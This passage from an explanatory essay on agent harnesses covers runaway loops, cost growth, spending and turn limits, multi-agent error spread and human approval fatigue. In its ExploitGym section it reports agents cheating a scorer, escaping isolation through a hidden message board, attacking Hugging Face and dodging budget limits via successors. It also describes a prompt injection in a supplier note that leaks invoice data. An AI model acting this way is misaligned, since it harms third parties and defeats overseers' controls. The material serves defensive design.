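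The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents get stuck in runaway loops in practice, because a scan of source code can't show how often anyone uses the faulty function or how often the model stops promptly by itself. The scan also excludes runs that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code, such as a false belief about a payment.

Even as a count of faulty code, 68 is too low. When Hou and colleagues checked alerts from two simpler methods, they found seven more failures that IAL-Scan had missed. One method was to ask Codex to look for such loops, with a limit of three minutes per project. Codex raised 140 alerts, which included 50 of the 68 failures. The comparison favors IAL-Scan, since the 68 are by definition failures it found, but the result suggests that a developer could learn something by asking a coding agent to do the same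 check.

### The web-search loop line by line

The paper's main example comes from an open-source project called Bisheng, in the code that calls models from the company Moonshot. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
1   finish_reason = none
2   while finish_reason is none or finish_reason is "tool_calls":
3       reply = call_model(messages)
4       finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
5       for tool_call in reply.tool_calls:
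6           if tool_call is a web search:
7               messages = messages + reply + search_arguments
8           else:
9               break
10  return reply
```

Line 1 sets the finish reason to "none", so the first pass always happens. Line 2 repeats the steps below it while the finish reason is missing or indicates a tool request. Line 3 sends the messages to the model, and line 4 stores the reason the model stopped writing, such as a finished answer or a request for a tool.

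Lines 5 to 7 go through the requested tools. For a web search, the program adds the model's reply and the search arguments to the messages. It then returns to line 2, where the finish reason is still "tool_calls", and line 3 sends the longer set of messages. If the model asks for another search, the program repeats these steps.

The `break` in line 9 exits only the inner loop that begins in line 5. If the model's first request is for some other tool, the program returns to line 2 without adding anything to the messages, and line 3 sends the same input again. The program reaches line 10 only when a reply has some other finish reason. If the provider omits the finish reason, the program calls the model again even after a complete answer.

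The code has no limit on passes, time or tokens. The loop is also easy to miss because it sits inside the function that other parts of the program use to call the model. In the eight-line agent loop, this inner loop would run entirely within line 3, so a hundred searches would count as one turn and the cap in line 2 would never take effect.

### Exits and limits that don't bound the loop

The Bisheng loop ends when the model stops requesting searches, and in ordinary use this probably works. If the model has a 50% chance of stopping after each search, the chance that it is still searching after twenty is about one in a million, so a developer's tests would almost certainly pass.

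But that chance can change during a run. If the searches return nothing useful and the context fills with failed attempts, the chance of stopping might drop to 1% per search. The run would then have a 37% chance of still going after a hundred searches. An exit that depends on the model's output is not an effective bound, because the model decides whether to stop from the same context that got it stuck. Hou and colleagues also point out that an untrusted user could write a request that keeps the model asking for tools.

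A limit outside the model's control can also fail if it covers only part of the loop. Suppose the harness gives the refund agent fifteen turns for each request. The agent finishes the kettle case in five, but the shop's system fails to mark the request as closed. The tool that opens the next request then returns the kettle complaint again, and the agent starts over with fifteen new turns. It could repeat this all night without reaching the limit, and could pay the refund each time unless the payment tool blocks it.

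Hou and colleagues describe the general case, in which an evaluator reviews an agent's work and can send it back for revision. Limiting the agent's turns per attempt doesn't limit the number of revisions. If the limit is ten turns and the evaluator rejects the work fifty times, the agent can take 500 turns or more without exceeding the limit.

Commercial software, such as Anthropic's agent software, can behave in a similar way. Users can send new messages while the agent is working. If a message is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, the software starts work on that message and resets the count. This makes sense when a person has asked a new question. But a script that automatically sends "continue" could keep the run going long past the limit, so the developer would need a separate limit on the whole session.

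### What each extra turn costs

The harness sends the earlier context again with every model call, so later turns cost more than early ones. Let *P* be the number of tokens in the fixed opening text (the instructions, tool descriptions and task), and let *d* be the number of new tokens that each turn adds through the model's reply and the tool output. The first call then processes *P* tokens, the second *P* + *d*, and call number *k* processes *P* + (*k* − 1)*d*. Adding these up over *T* turns gives

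total input = *TP* + *dT*(*T* − 1)/2

With *P* = 5,000 and *d* = 2,000, ten turns process 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 tokens. A hundred turns process 500,000 + 9,900,000, or 10.4 million. The run is ten times as long but uses 74 times as much input. The model's output costs extra.

Providers usually charge less for text when they can reuse computation they have already done on it, a practice called caching. Anthropic's software automatically caches the instructions and tool descriptions. If the cache covers the whole earlier conversation, only about 203,000 of the 10.4 million tokens in the hundred-turn run are processed as new.

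Suppose the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for repeated text. The hundred-turn run then costs as much as 1.2 million ordinary tokens, and the ten-turn run as much as about 35,000. Caching makes both runs much cheaper, but the longer one still costs about 35 times as much. The discount depends on the earlier text staying the same, so a harness that puts the current time at the top of every request would lose most of it.

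Compaction slows the growth but removes an accidental limit on the run's length. If the model can take at most 200,000 tokens, then without compaction the run above reaches that size after about 98 turns and fails. If the harness instead cuts the context to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000, the run can continue indefinitely, with the average call processing about 110,000 tokens. A thousand turns would use about 110 million input tokens.

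### A bill of just under $500

In July 2026, Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, found that his agent had been spending money while he traveled. He writes in *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) that a glitch had erased his conversations in OpenAI's Codex app, so he reinstalled the app and asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent began reviewing the same data repeatedly. It was running on a computer at home, and he wasn't checking it because his connection in Europe was unreliable.

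His account bought another $5 of credit whenever it ran out, more than twenty times on some days. He was charged just under $500 in total, and OpenAI gave him no refund. The only explanation he reports came from Codex, which had written the agent's prompt and said the agent had taken it "too literally". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can be wrong about its own behavior.

Each automatic purchase renewed the agent's $5 credit, much as each request gave the refund agent fifteen new turns, so the credit did not limit total spending. The agent used it up nearly a hundred times. Albergotti had never capped the automatic purchases, and he advises readers to do so. A monthly cap of $50 would have ended the run at about a tenth of the cost, even if nobody had looked at the computer.

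### Limits on turns, time and money

A turn limit is the simplest bound to add. The developer can set it somewhat higher than the number of turns that successful past runs took. Seven steps were enough for nearly all of ReAct's correct answers on HotpotQA, but a coding agent that edits a large program needs a much higher limit.

Frameworks differ in the protection they provide by default. The table below is based on documentation for several common tools, including OpenAI's *Running agents*, LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* and Docker's *Budget*, and on pages from OpenHands, which makes a coding agent, and OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models.

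| Software | Default protection | When a limit or detector is triggered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent software for JavaScript | 10 turns | The program raises an error |
| LangChain's LangGraph | A maximum number of steps | The program raises an error |
| Anthropic's agent software | None on turns or spending | The run ends with an error result, and the developer can resume it |
| Docker's agent software | None on money, tokens or working time | The run ends with a message naming the limit |
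| OpenHands | A repetition detector | The software can stop the run |
| OpenRouter's model-calling tool | None; the repetition detector is off | – |

These limits count different things. OpenAI's *Runner* counts model calls, while LangGraph counts workflow steps, and a step may not involve a model.

Turn limits sometimes stop good runs. LangChain warns that complex workflows can reach the default limit without an infinite loop, and tells developers they can raise it, giving 1,000 as an example. Raising the limit may be right for a particular workflow, but a developer who raises it every time it stops a good run ends up with a limit that provides very little protection.

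A run that is stopped by a limit can also lose useful work. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user reported that after an agent reached its limit, they could no longer retrieve its last tool result, though some of the work seemed complete. Trying again produced the same error. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* suggests returning the current state just before the limit. The Python version of OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how a developer can replace the error with a prepared answer, such as a statement that the agent couldn't finish in time. The answer has to make clear that the task is unfinished, or a later program may treat the task as complete.

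A time limit catches a slow loop that takes few turns, but a tool that is waiting for a large file may look just as slow. Docker counts only the time the agents spend working, so the limit doesn't expire while the user is away. But it checks its limits only between turns and won't interrupt a model call or tool that has already started. A harness that works this way could miss a loop like Bisheng's, which runs inside a single call, so the developer also needs a time limit on each call.

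Money limits have a similar gap. The last turn before the check can push spending over the budget, and by the formula above, late turns are expensive. Turn 100 in the example processes 203,000 tokens by itself. Docker therefore advises setting the limit somewhat below the most the user can afford to spend.

A budget also has to cover all the agents in a run. Docker makes agents that use the same named budget share one amount, because with separate allowances ten agents could spend ten times the intended limit. Anthropic's spending cap also includes subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. When spending reaches the cap, the software blocks new subagents and stops those still running in the background. A developer who sets Anthropic's turn limit but not its spending cap may therefore still get a large bill.

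A model's price can also be missing, for example when the model runs on a company's own server, and Docker then counts the model as free. Docker shows a warning, and the developer can enter a price. A token limit would cover the model either way, because it doesn't depend on the price.

A spending limit is safest outside the harness, with the company that charges the money. When Willison let Claude Code test how quickly applications started on a hosting service, he created a separate organization there with a $5 budget and issued a key that worked only within it. A faulty harness could not have spent more than that on hosting, though the limit didn't cover model calls. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* relays similar advice from the security company Forcepoint, which recommends separate budgets for keys, users and teams. Forcepoint has a commercial interest in the problem,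 but the advice is sound because a single company-wide budget lets one agent use up everyone else's share.

Some loops cost little to run but do most of their damage through external effects. An agent can send a duplicate payment on its second attempt, long before it reaches any reasonable limit on turns or tokens. The payment tool therefore needs a limit on the number of payments per order as well as its cap on the total. This limit sometimes blocks a legitimate second refund, and it doesn't constrain an agent that only searches.

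### Repetition detectors

A repetition detector looks for signs that the agent is stuck, so it can stop a run well before the turn limit. OpenHands stops a run after the same action produces the same result four times, or an error three times. It also looks for three messages in a row without progress, two actions that alternate over six cycles, and repeated errors caused by an overfull context.

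OpenRouter's detector compares the inputs of successive tool calls, including empty or badly formed ones. It also covers tools that run on OpenRouter's own servers, such as web search. Those calls aren't visible to the developer's program, so it can't count them. The detector checks for repeated text too, which would catch an agent that keeps announcing its next step without taking it.

A loop check that compares inputs will miss an agent that searches for "4471" and then "#4471", because the inputs differ. *Module loop_detector*, part of a small open-source project, compares results instead. If an agent calls the same tool five times with different inputs and gets the identical result each time, the detector treats the run as stuck. It first issues a warning, then blocks the call, and finally ends the run.

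This works for the refund agent if the database returns "service unavailable" every time. It fails if the message contains the time, because "service unavailable at 09:14" and "service unavailable at 09:15" are different results. The developer can remove times and reference numbers before comparing results, but this takes some work for each tool and can remove the one detail that shows progress.

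Legitimate waiting causes false alarms. An agent that checks whether a bank has completed a payment may get "pending" many times before it gets "paid". PraisonAI, another agent framework, advises developers to raise the threshold or switch off the relevant detector for such tasks. A better design is to have the harness check the bank every few minutes, without calling the model, and return the result to the agent when the status changes or an hour has passed. The agent then makes only one tool call, so the detector can stay on.

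Detectors are also weak against loops that change form, like those in Magentic-One, because no two actions need to match. The documentation for these detectors doesn't report how many stuck runs they catch or how many good runs they stop, so a developer would have to measure both on saved runs.

### Checks for progress

A progress check measures whether the task is getting closer to completion, regardless of how the agent behaves. For a coding agent, the harness might run the tests every ten turns and stop the run if the number of passing tests hasn't risen in the last thirty turns. This can catch an agent that makes a different useless edit each time, which a repetition detector would miss.

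It is hard to choose a measure of progress that changes at the right pace. A coding agent may spend forty turns reading a program before it fixes anything, and a repair sometimes breaks several tests before it fixes them all. A strict check would end both runs too early. The harness can reduce this risk by asking a person whether to continue instead of ending the run, though this interrupts them.

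The check also has to use evidence that the agent can't easily produce without doing the work. The refund agent's count of closed complaints would fail this test. A check that relies on the model's own report of its progress has the same weakness as Bisheng's exit. The harness could instead count the orders for which the bank has confirmed a payment, plus the cases the agent has passed to a person.

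### Limits for the refund agent

A normal refund takes five model calls, which use 45,000 input tokens in total, based on the earlier figures. In the loop where the kettle complaint keeps returning, a pass every two minutes would use about 16 million tokens over a twelve-hour night. The limits below are illustrative starting points, and the shop would adjust them after looking at real runs.

| Limit | Possible setting | Stops a good run when | Misses |
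|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per request | 15 | One complaint covers several orders | The same request returning as a new one |
| Tokens per day, across all requests | 10 million | A faulty product brings in unusually many claims | Costly mistakes that take few turns |
| Time per model or tool call | 2 minutes | The order database is slow but working | Many short calls |
| Payments per order | 1 without approval | A customer returns two items separately | Loops that make no payments |
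| Identical results | 4 in a row | The agent is waiting for a bank | Messages that contain the time |
| Turns without a resolved case | 40 | Several difficult cases arrive together | Cases wrongly recorded as resolved |

The daily token limit should come first because it covers loops nobody has anticipated, provided every model call goes through the same account. It would still allow the $380 payment to the wrong customer, which took only a few turns, so the payment limit is nearly as urgent. When a limit stops the agent, the harness should leave the complaint open and save the last tool outputs so a clerk can see what has happened before trying again.

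## Connecting one agent's output to another agent's input

Suppose the shop divides the refund agent's work among three agents that send one another messages. The first reads the complaint and looks up the order, the second reviews the claim, and the third pays. The first agent swaps two digits, as before, and reports "order 4417, coffee machine, $380, arrived cracked". The reviewer applies the shop's rule on faulty goods and replies "approved, full refund". The payment agent has two messages that agree about the order, so it sends $380 to the wrong customer.

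Like a tool output, a message from another agent enters the context as text and stays there. But the order lookup reads a database that doesn't depend on the agents' conclusions, so its output can contradict a mistaken one. The reviewer had only the first agent's summary, so its approval added no information about which order the customer meant. Agents can keep exchanging messages like these without receiving any outside information.

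When agents repeat one another's answers, their agreement can look like independent confirmation. Suppose five agents judge whether a claim is valid, and each is right 80% of the time. If they judge independently, all five are wrong in about 3 cases in 10,000, so a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. If four of them copy the first, they always agree, and they are wrong in one case out of five. An agent that reads five matching answers can't tell from them whether they were copied.

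When agents can start other agents, a limit on each one doesn't limit the total work. If every agent may take 20 turns and start three helpers, one agent and four generations of helpers make 121 agents, which can take up to 2,420 turns in total.

### Repeated model calls without tools

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, studied a very simple loop in which a model's output becomes its own next input:

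*a*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the text after round *t*, and *F* inserts that text into a fixed prompt and calls the model. Tacheny tracked the meaning from round to round with software that represents each text as a point, with similar texts close together. He measured similarity with a score calibrated against human ratings. A cluster is a stretch of successive rounds whose texts stay close together, apart from brief exceptions. Tacheny defines three kinds of behavior, and the last column shows how each might look between two agents at the shop.

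| Behavior | Definition | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Contractive | From some round on, the text stays within a single cluster | A writer and an editor keep polishing the same apology |
| Oscillatory | The text alternates among a limited number of clusters and keeps returning to them | The writer offers store credit, the editor changes it to a refund, and the writer changes it back |
| Exploratory | The text keeps moving and never settles | A discussion of one kettle turns to packaging, then suppliers, then the shop's strategy |

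Tacheny ran two loops of 50 rounds on a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, both starting with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In the paraphrase loop, the model had to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. Similarity between successive versions ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original settled near 0.75. In the negation loop, the model had to summarize the text and then negate its main idea abstractly. Similarity between successive versions was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and the versions formed no cluster.

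The paraphrase loop settled on a meaning different from the original. By round 20 the sentence described a "shared emotional vocabulary", and by round 50 it included the claim that music had been a unifying force "for centuries". The original sentence mentions neither emotions nor centuries. Each rewrite changed the previous one slightly, and the model was never given the original again. A similarity alarm might not have caught the additions. In Tacheny's calibration, at least 95% of the pairs that people consider truly similar score above about 0.65, so an alarm set at that threshold would not have gone off at 0.75.

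Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls which behavior occurs. The experiment shows that two prompts can produce very different behavior in the same model, but it can't support much more than that because it used one model, one starting sentence and two prompts chosen as extremes. Whether the paraphrase loop had settled also depends on how strict the clustering is. The same 50 rounds form one cluster at the loosest setting, two at the middle one and five at the strictest. Neither loop oscillated, even though repeated negation seems a likely way to make a text swing back and forth, so the oscillatory type is defined but still has no example.

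Unlike these loops, an agent with tools can receive a fact that contradicts the current text, and its harness normally adds each new message to the history instead of replacing the old one. We therefore can't use the experiment to predict whether the shop's agents would settle, or after how many messages. It still gives a reason not to treat agreement between agents as a sign that a task is finished, because a loop can become stable while its content is wrong. A repetition detector would miss both loops because the wording kept changing.

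### How errors pass between agents

Cemri and Pan (2025) led a widely used study of why systems with several agents fail. The researchers read records of about 150 runs by hand and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into system design problems, poor coordination between agents, and verification failures. They refined the definitions until annotators largely agreed, then had a language model label more runs.

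Step repetition, in which agents redo completed work, made up 15.7% of the failures. Verification failures made up 23.5% and included ending the task too early, skipping a check, and checking something incorrectly. The percentages for all 14 kinds add up to about 100, so they are shares of the failures the researchers labeled, not of runs. The models are now old, and newer ones may fail in different proportions.

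Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, and their results suggest that connections between agents carry errors more often than they create them. In 71 runs, the earliest error was in an agent's task knowledge, such as its plan or evidence. In only 11 runs, the earliest error was in what the agents used to coordinate, such as messages, shared memory and handoffs, and ten of those errors arose while the system was setting up the task. A language model assigned these categories, so the exact counts are uncertain.

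A misdirected message can stall a run. In one case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Unlike a failed tool call, which usually returns an error, a message to the wrong recipient may return nothing. A harness can expose the problem by setting a deadline for each request and telling the agent if no answer has arrived by then.

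*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports three cases in which agents misled one another while estimating the probability of an event. In the first, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the second, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, the agents converged on a midpoint. The second case is closest to the coffee-machine refund, because each stage assumed that an earlier stage had done the checking.

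These are single cases, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) based its list of failures only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so neither source can show how likely one agent's error is to spread to the next. The shop could estimate that likelihood by planting a wrong order number again, this time in the first agent's report, and counting how often the reviewer objects and how often the payment agent pays anyway.

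### Conversations that don't end

Agents can also keep one another running. Let *m* be the average number of replies that each message triggers. One message leads to *m* replies, those lead to *m*² more, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

Suppose five agents share a chat in which everyone reads every message, and each reader has a 20% chance of replying. Each message then gets an average of *m* = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 replies, and a conversation lasts five messages on average. Adding two agents with the same habits raises *m* to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, so a conversation can grow without end even though no agent has changed its behavior. Two agents that always answer each other have an *m* of exactly 1, so they never stop. The scan of GitHub projects found such conversations in public code.

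Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, observed six agents that ran around the clock with their own e-mail accounts, lasting memory and access to a shared chat service. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. One of the eleven case studies describes looping that wasted resources. The paper also reports uncontrolled resource consumption and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another.

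In a setup like this, the harness by default starts a new turn every 30 minutes so that an agent that has finished its reply can check for work. The harness can also run scheduled tasks. The agents could edit the instruction files that the harness inserts at every turn. If an agent copies another agent's bad advice into one of these files, the advice reappears on every later turn, even after the original message has dropped out of the context.

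Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents were less independent than this suggests. The agents rarely scheduled work for themselves, timed check-ins often failed because of software faults, and people initiated most activity. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study shows that these problems can occur in realistic conditions but not how often they do.

### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

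The largest known case of agents using one another's output as input took place in July 2026. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examine the board and about 1,300 records of agents' runs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings.

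Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, so they looked for ways to deceive the scoring program. They had a general method of cheating within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). But they believed the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject improperly obtained answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

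The false belief came from the agents' reading of the paper that describes the test. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent joined, and the board's founder passed the belief on to it as a known fact. The newcomer became a leading coordinator and assigned other agents to get around the imaginary check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, mainly as a search for clues about the scorer. Over several days, hundreds of agents therefore worked on a problem that one accurate fact from outside could have removed, though they would also have learned from it that their cheating worked.

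The board let agents do things they could not have done in isolation. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the others. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The board also served as memory, because an agent's messages remained there when a technical reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its recent history.

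The board weakened the limits on individual agents in the same way. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that, as its computing budget ran down, the founding agent handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. The founder's limit still applied to it, but the project continued under the successor's budget.

Participation also spread quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Wijk and colleagues write that agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

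The investigators can't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them, and they had no matching group without a message board for comparison. They think that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably have missed some of the group's milestones if they had worked alone. But the agents in the group also came into conflict, and by July 13 they had not found the general way past the scorer that they wanted. The investigators relied on other AI agents to read most of the material, and they warn that the AI readers may have exaggerated how impressive the cooperation was.

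### What a second agent can add

Connected agents can still be useful for tasks that divide naturally, such as a search through many sources. In Anthropic's research feature for Claude, a lead agent plans the work and creates other agents that search at the same time. Each of these agents brings back material from outside the loop, and the lead agent doesn't need every full page in its own context.

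Combining independent judgements can also be more accurate than relying on a single one. In the earlier example with five agents that are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent. If they all copy the same answer, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

Some direct evidence supports checking. When Cemri and Pan added a step that compared the work with the overall objective, task success improved by 15.6%. That step applied a standard missing from earlier checks, so the gain doesn't show that any extra reviewer would help. The monitor that checked final answers against the original tool outputs also reduced fabrication.

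In the Hugging Face investigation, one review was not independent enough. An analysis agent read a record in which another agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as something harmless, but did not make the deception clear in its write-up. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again. It replied that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change, even though those agents were also under investigation.

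### Designing the connections

If ten agents can all write to one another, there are 90 one-way routes for messages. If one of the ten is a coordinator and the others can exchange messages only with it, there are 18, which makes it easier to record the traffic and find the source of an error. However, the coordinator can spread a false belief to every other agent. The restriction also has to apply to every service the agents share, because they can exchange messages through systems that nobody intended for conversation, as OpenAI's agents did when they built their message board.

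A shared memory spreads corrections and mistakes equally quickly. Separate records keep agents' judgements independent but lead to other failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes agents that delegate a task but don't integrate the result, or never discover that another agent has the ability they need. The paper also claims that agents don't repeat steps when each holds its own context, which seems too strong as a general rule because ReAct agents repeated steps while working alone.

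The shop can combine the two by sharing the sources and keeping the conclusions separate at first. All three agents could read the complaint and the live order record, but the reviewer would write down its decision before seeing the first agent's report. If the reviewer and the first agent disagreed, each would then see the other's reasons. Each refund would need an extra lookup and more input tokens.

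The agents that work on a complaint need to share a single budget, like the shared budgets in Docker's software, and a successor should receive whatever is left, not a new budget. The shop also needs to cap the messages per complaint, because a long conversation can consist of many short runs that each end normally. Payment limits have to cover the whole group too. Each agent should still have its own smaller limit, so that one stuck agent can't use up the shared budget.

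Giving a reviewer different evidence matters more than giving it a different role, as the finding on judges and unused evidence suggested. Two agents based on the same model may still misread a record in the same way, for example by reading $83 as $38. When the answer is a number or a name, a short program is often a better second reviewer than another model.

Before choosing among these designs, the shop should ask whether it needs three agents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) reports that some teams choose a design because it sounds sophisticated, and advises them to start with the simplest one that could work. For refunds, that is probably the original single agent, with the harness taking the order number from the complaint. Taking the number from there would have stopped the $380 payment.

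## Deciding where a person reviews the loop

A harness can take the order number from the complaint and cap the refund, but it can't judge whether a customer has a fair reason for claiming late. For decisions like that, the shop may want a clerk to review the agent's work. She could do so at five points.

| Point of review | What the clerk sees | What the agent does meanwhile | Errors that stay hidden |
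|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Waits before its first action | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, such as looking up order 4417 |
| Approving each action | One tool call at a time | Stops at every call | Harm that comes from several calls together, and anything she no longer reads closely |
| Approving chosen kinds of action | Payments, for example, with the evidence for each | Works freely until it requests a payment | Errors in actions that nobody thought to include |
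| Watching a live run | Calls and outputs as they appear | Keeps working | Rare errors after a long quiet stretch, and payments that go out before she can react |
| Reviewing the record | The whole run and its result | Has already finished | Anything the harness didn't record |

Approving a plan takes only one decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. In the refund example, though, both runs had the same plan: look up the order, refund the price, and confirm by e-mail. The plan was good, but reviewing it would not have shown a clerk the swapped digits. The harness also has to store the approved plan, because compaction can drop it like any other early instruction.

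If the clerk approves only some actions, somebody has to choose which ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the harmless ones, and a person decides on the rest. The shop would allow lookups, block refunds above the order's price, and send other payments to the clerk. E-mails are harder to classify. Sending one costs nothing, but nobody can recall it, and if it promises a refund, the shop may have to pay.

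The clerk also needs more options than approving or rejecting an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person who changes the details of an action before it runs. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the clerk only rejects a $380 payment, the agent may split it into two smaller payments, but replying "wrong customer, find the order again" corrects the error behind the request.

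### The time it takes to approve 200 actions

Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of which are payments, and the clerk spends 15 seconds on each approval. Approving every action takes 50 minutes, while approving only the payments takes two and a half minutes.

The 50 minutes are also split across 200 separate reviews. If the clerk goes to lunch, the agent waits at its next lookup. If only payments need approval, the harness can hold one payment while the agent starts on another complaint. Willison objects to approving almost every command because it makes coding agents much less effective at solving problems by trial and error.

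People spend about 15 seconds on a simple approval prompt, which may not be enough to catch an unsafe request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Those who saw only a short description of the action took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

### Approval fatigue

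People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

These rates don't prove that reviewers were careless. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too, and people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design. To measure attention, a researcher has to include requests that reviewers should refuse.

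Anthropic commissioned a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when an agent asks for permission, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session they refused about 17% of such commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

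Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make that automated reviewer the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even so, 17% is a low refusal rate for people who had seen few prompts. The shop can't assume that a clerk will catch a wrong payment just because she sees ten payments a day.

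A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files.

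### Acceptable actions with a harmful result

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt shows only the next step. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name looks normal. Only someone who knows what went into the report can see that sending it breaks the user's rule.

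The shop could have the same problem if it let the agent change e-mail addresses and issue store credit. A stranger could ask to change the address on order 4471, then write from the new address an hour later to complain and request the refund as store credit. Approving both requests would send the customer's $38 to the stranger, but a clerk who saw them separately might do so because customers do change their addresses and many prefer credit.

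Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. They assigned 80 people to four kinds of prompt, and each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
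| The same facts, with the combined effect stated above the buttons | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more evidence. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest prompts. Half of the requests were unsafe, so these volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a clerk who might see one bad payment a month.

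The most detailed prompt takes about twice as long to review as a simple one. At 33 seconds each, reviewing ten payments takes five and a half minutes, while reviewing 200 actions takes almost two hours. The shop's clerk therefore has time to review each request carefully only if there are few to review.

Software can also follow the sequence. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues used a program that recorded which files came from which sources and blocked actions that broke the user's rule. With one agent, harmful actions went through in 6 of 120 attacked runs, compared with 52 without the block. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. But the program needs complete records. When some were missing and it blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 76.7% of the legitimate tasks.

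OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports a similar view with experience from a model that works for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI found that checking single actions was not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It then added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

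When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It gives no detection rate or count of false alarms, but says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. With a monitor like this, the clerk makes occasional decisions instead of watching constantly, but she still depends on it to flag the right actions.

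### Reading the record instead of the agent's summary

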